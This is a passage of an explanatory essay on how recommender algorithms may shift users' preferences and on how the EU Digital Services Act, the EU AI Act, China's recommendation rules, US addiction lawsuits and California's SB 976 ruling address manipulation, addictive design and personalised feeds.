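*Algorithmic Challenges to Autonomous Choice* (Gal, 2018) describes a conflict between efficiently satisfying people's short-term preferences and protecting their long-term ability to form preferences. An assistant that chooses for a person can weaken that ability even when it picks exactly what they want.

A summary of the article, *Algorithms Challenge Human Autonomous Choice* (Gal, 2017), considers several reasons for valuing choice. One is that people who choose for themselves may get what they want, though an algorithm can often do better. But if the ability to make decisions weakens without use, people who hand over small decisions may get worse at large ones. People also form an identity and take responsibility through their choices, and the liberal political tradition values choosing as part of controlling one's own life. For some decisions, such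 as picking a partner or voting, making the choice may matter more than reaching the best outcome.

Deciding to use an algorithm is itself a choice, an objection Gal calls the "choice paradox" and takes seriously. A person could remain in control of their life by making the big decisions and leaving the details to software. Making every small decision alone can also be a burden, and less time spent comparing detergents leaves more for choices the person cares about.

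This reply works best when people understand what they are handing over and can easily take it back. Someone who starts a playlist called "A way into jazz" has agreed to the change it may bring. The reply is weaker when a system adjusts its own weights, because a user who chooses a feed in January has not chosen the weights it will have in June, and may have no information about which factors the algorithm considers. By June, the feed may also have shaped the user's tastes, so a decision to keep it is the later self's approval, which has the weakness already described.

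Asking users to choose again every few months, and showing them how their feed had changed, would partly answer this objection. Gal also asks whether the law should set a minimum age for using such algorithms. California has since faced that question with personalised feeds.

### What the statutes cover

The main laws on recommenders and AI regulate disclosure, user controls, particular techniques and harm. They don't treat changing a user's preferences as a wrong in itself.

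Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to describe the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. They must explain which criteria matter most and why, and tell users about any options for changing the parameters. Under Article 38, very large platforms and search engines (at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) must also offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling.

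These rules would help the football fan only to a limited extent. A platform could truthfully state that it considers viewing history without telling him that his feed has moved toward gambling. A feed not based on profiling would stop using the platform's estimate of him, but it would not restore his old tastes. In the experiment on X's 2023 algorithm, people who switched to a chronological feed kept much the same opinions.

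Articles 34 and 35 are broader. They require the very large services to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from the design of their recommenders. These include serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being, and harm to minors, public health and elections. A feed that led many people into problem gambling could fall under these articles even if nobody intended it, but a harmless shift in taste from pop to jazz would not.

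The EU's AI Act addresses manipulation directly. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques if four further conditions hold:

1. The technique has the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour.
2. It does so by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. It causes them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
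4. The decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The AI Act's ban on manipulation has applied since February 2, 2025. It covers effects as well as aims, so a regulator need not prove that a company wanted to distort anyone's behaviour. But the word "purposefully" in the ban still raises the problem of intent. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that lawyers could look for intent in the designers' aims, the product's purpose, the user's intention or the foreseeable effects. Foreseeable effects may be the most workable basis for systems that learn, because a company can be held responsible for what it should have expected even if no one can interpret the system's weights.

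The jazz service would probably be allowed because it does no significant harm. The gambling feed might be illegal if it deceived viewers or impaired their judgement, but ranking videos by predicted clicks may not count as a manipulative technique. The predictability case fits the law worst, because the law requires a harmful decision and the user may never make one that stands out. *Manipulation and the AI Act* notes that the harm can instead build up, with people losing years to mindless scrolling.

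Article 15 of the same law refers explicitly to feedback loops. Developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after they go on sale or into use must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's future inputs. This feedback produces estimate drift. The high-risk category covers areas such as employment, education and credit, so a system that targets job advertisements could have to meet this requirement, but one that recommends videos usually would not.

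The EU AI Act, as passed in 2024, set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most of its high-risk rules. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for systems in areas such as employment, and August 2028 at the latest for AI in regulated products.

China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect on March 1, 2022. They require providers to tell users that an algorithm is making recommendations and to publish its basic principles, purposes and main mechanisms. Providers must let users turn off personalised recommendations or choose a version not based on their personal characteristics. They must also let users select or delete the labels that the system uses to target them.

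This last right comes closest to letting people correct the system's estimate. The football fan could delete a "gambling" label, although a model might still hold the same information in a learned vector without readable labels. The Chinese rules also prohibit algorithms that induce addiction or excessive spending, which could cover the gambling feed more directly than the EU's ban on manipulative techniques does.

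### Findings about compulsive use

The main findings of 2026 concern how long and how compulsively people use platforms, which is a separate problem from changed preferences. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, someone can watch more than they want to without any change in taste. A listener can also come to love jazz without spending more time on the app.

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case about a young woman's addiction to their products, which she had used since childhood. In June the court refused to overturn the verdict. The jury had to consider whether the products' design had harmed her, not whether recommendations had given her new interests. PPC Land's *Meta and TikTok lose as judge finds minors feeds are not protected* (2026) reports that verdicts in such California cases have drawn comparisons to tobacco litigation.

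That comparison fits the claims about compulsion better than it would fit claims about taste. A lawyer arguing that a feed had changed someone's interests would need evidence of what that person would have liked with a different feed, and a platform's logs don't contain it.

The European Commission preliminarily found on July 10 that Meta had breached the Digital Services Act through the addictive design of Facebook and Instagram. According to PPC Land, the Commission expects Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default. A similar preliminary finding against TikTok in February also named push notifications and the recommender system. Both companies can still contest the findings. Turning off autoplay would make it easier to stop watching but would not change the recommender's estimate of each user.

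Other American cases also focus on use. In 2023, attorneys general from across the country sued Meta over features that they say drive excessive use by children and teenagers. On August 10, 2026, the California Attorney General's Office announced that a federal appeals court had refused to stop the trial, which was due to begin that week (*Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order*).

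Courts have not accepted every claim of this kind. A California appeals court declined to revive four school districts' lawsuits against Meta, Google, Snapchat and TikTok over children's mental health. It agreed with a lower court that the districts could not sue the companies for negligence and nuisance (Law360, *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*).

### California's law on personalised feeds

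California's Senate Bill 976 regulates recommenders more directly by prohibiting companies from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's verified consent, unless the company does not know that the user is a minor. Companies must also let parents limit a child's daily time on such a feed and choose a default feed that does not use the child's data. The time limit is one hour a day unless a parent changes it. From January 1, 2027, companies must follow state regulations on assessing whether users are minors.

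The definition of an addictive feed covers most feeds that select or rank user-posted media based on information about the person or their device. There are exceptions, such as when someone has expressly asked for a particular creator's posts. Addiction isn't part of the definition, so a personalised feed of users' jazz videos would count as much as one of gambling videos. The law doesn't require anyone to show that a feed was covert, harmed a particular child or changed anyone's tastes.

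Meta, TikTok and Google, which owns YouTube, argued that the law violated their right to free speech. On August 5, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), refused to block these provisions. The companies had said their feeds carried a message along the lines of "we think you will find this interesting". Judge Edward Davila found that such a prediction was not the companies' own message, and called the feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". A company that shows someone cat videos, for example, isn't expressing its own opinion of cats.

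The companies replied that people design these systems, choose their goals and build moderation into them. The court distinguished moderation from personalisation. Moderation applies written rules, such as a ban on hate speech, and expresses a judgement about what is acceptable. Personalisation then ranks the remaining content by how likely a user is to act on it, such as by liking a post or finishing a video. The law does not regulate moderation, and the judge did not think that telling an algorithm to maximise engagement was expressive.

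The judge's comparison of a feed to a mirror describes the feedback loop poorly. In the news-and-cooking example, the feed reflected the system's mistaken estimate of the user's interests. A feed might also change those interests, which a mirror can't do. The word "perceived" allows for a mistaken estimate but not for a change in the user. Still, the judge was deciding whether a feed expresses the company's views, so his comparison is not a finding that feeds don't change users' tastes.

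The court may also have understated how much people at a company decide. X was not part of the case, but its published weights favour replies over likes. That decision affects what the system shows, even though it expresses no opinion about cats.

TikTok argued that the judge's reasoning would let a government stop the *New York Times* from recommending articles based on readers' stated interests (MediaPost, *California Blasts Platforms' Bid To Block Algo Restrictions*, 2026). Google called the decision unprecedented. Meta objected that the restrictions would make Facebook and Instagram "unrecognizable" (MediaPost, *Social Platforms Make New Push To Block Law Restricting Recommendations*, 2026). The legal scholar Clay Calvert argues that the ruling damages the platforms' free-speech rights and makes it harder for minors to find lawful content that they seem to enjoy (*A California Showdown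 Over Platforms' Expressive Rights*, 2026).

Calvert's point about minors is weaker if the feed helped create their enjoyment, because the argument then relies on the later self's approval. On the other side, the judge noted that minors can still search for anything they want. This preserves access, but not the chance of discovering something they would never have searched for, such as jazz for a teenager who had never heard of it.

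The companies' free-speech argument could also weaken their defence against a charge of manipulation. They need a feed to express their own judgement to win free-speech protection, but their defence is stronger if the feed only follows the user's interests. The two positions can be consistent, since an editor can choose articles to suit readers. Still, the more a company claims to shape what people see, the more reason a court has to ask how the feed affects them.

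The August 5 ruling is preliminary, and the court said further evidence could still show that the provisions are unconstitutional. Later that month, the judge also refused to suspend the provisions during the companies' appeal. MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026) reports that, in his view, the companies had not shown that complying in the meantime would cause them irreparable harm.

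California argued in its October brief to the appeals court that personalised feeds are "habit-forming, addictive" and harmful to children, according to MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026). Like the Los Angeles verdict, that argument is about compulsive use, so California could win the appeal without showing that a feed had changed any child's preferences.
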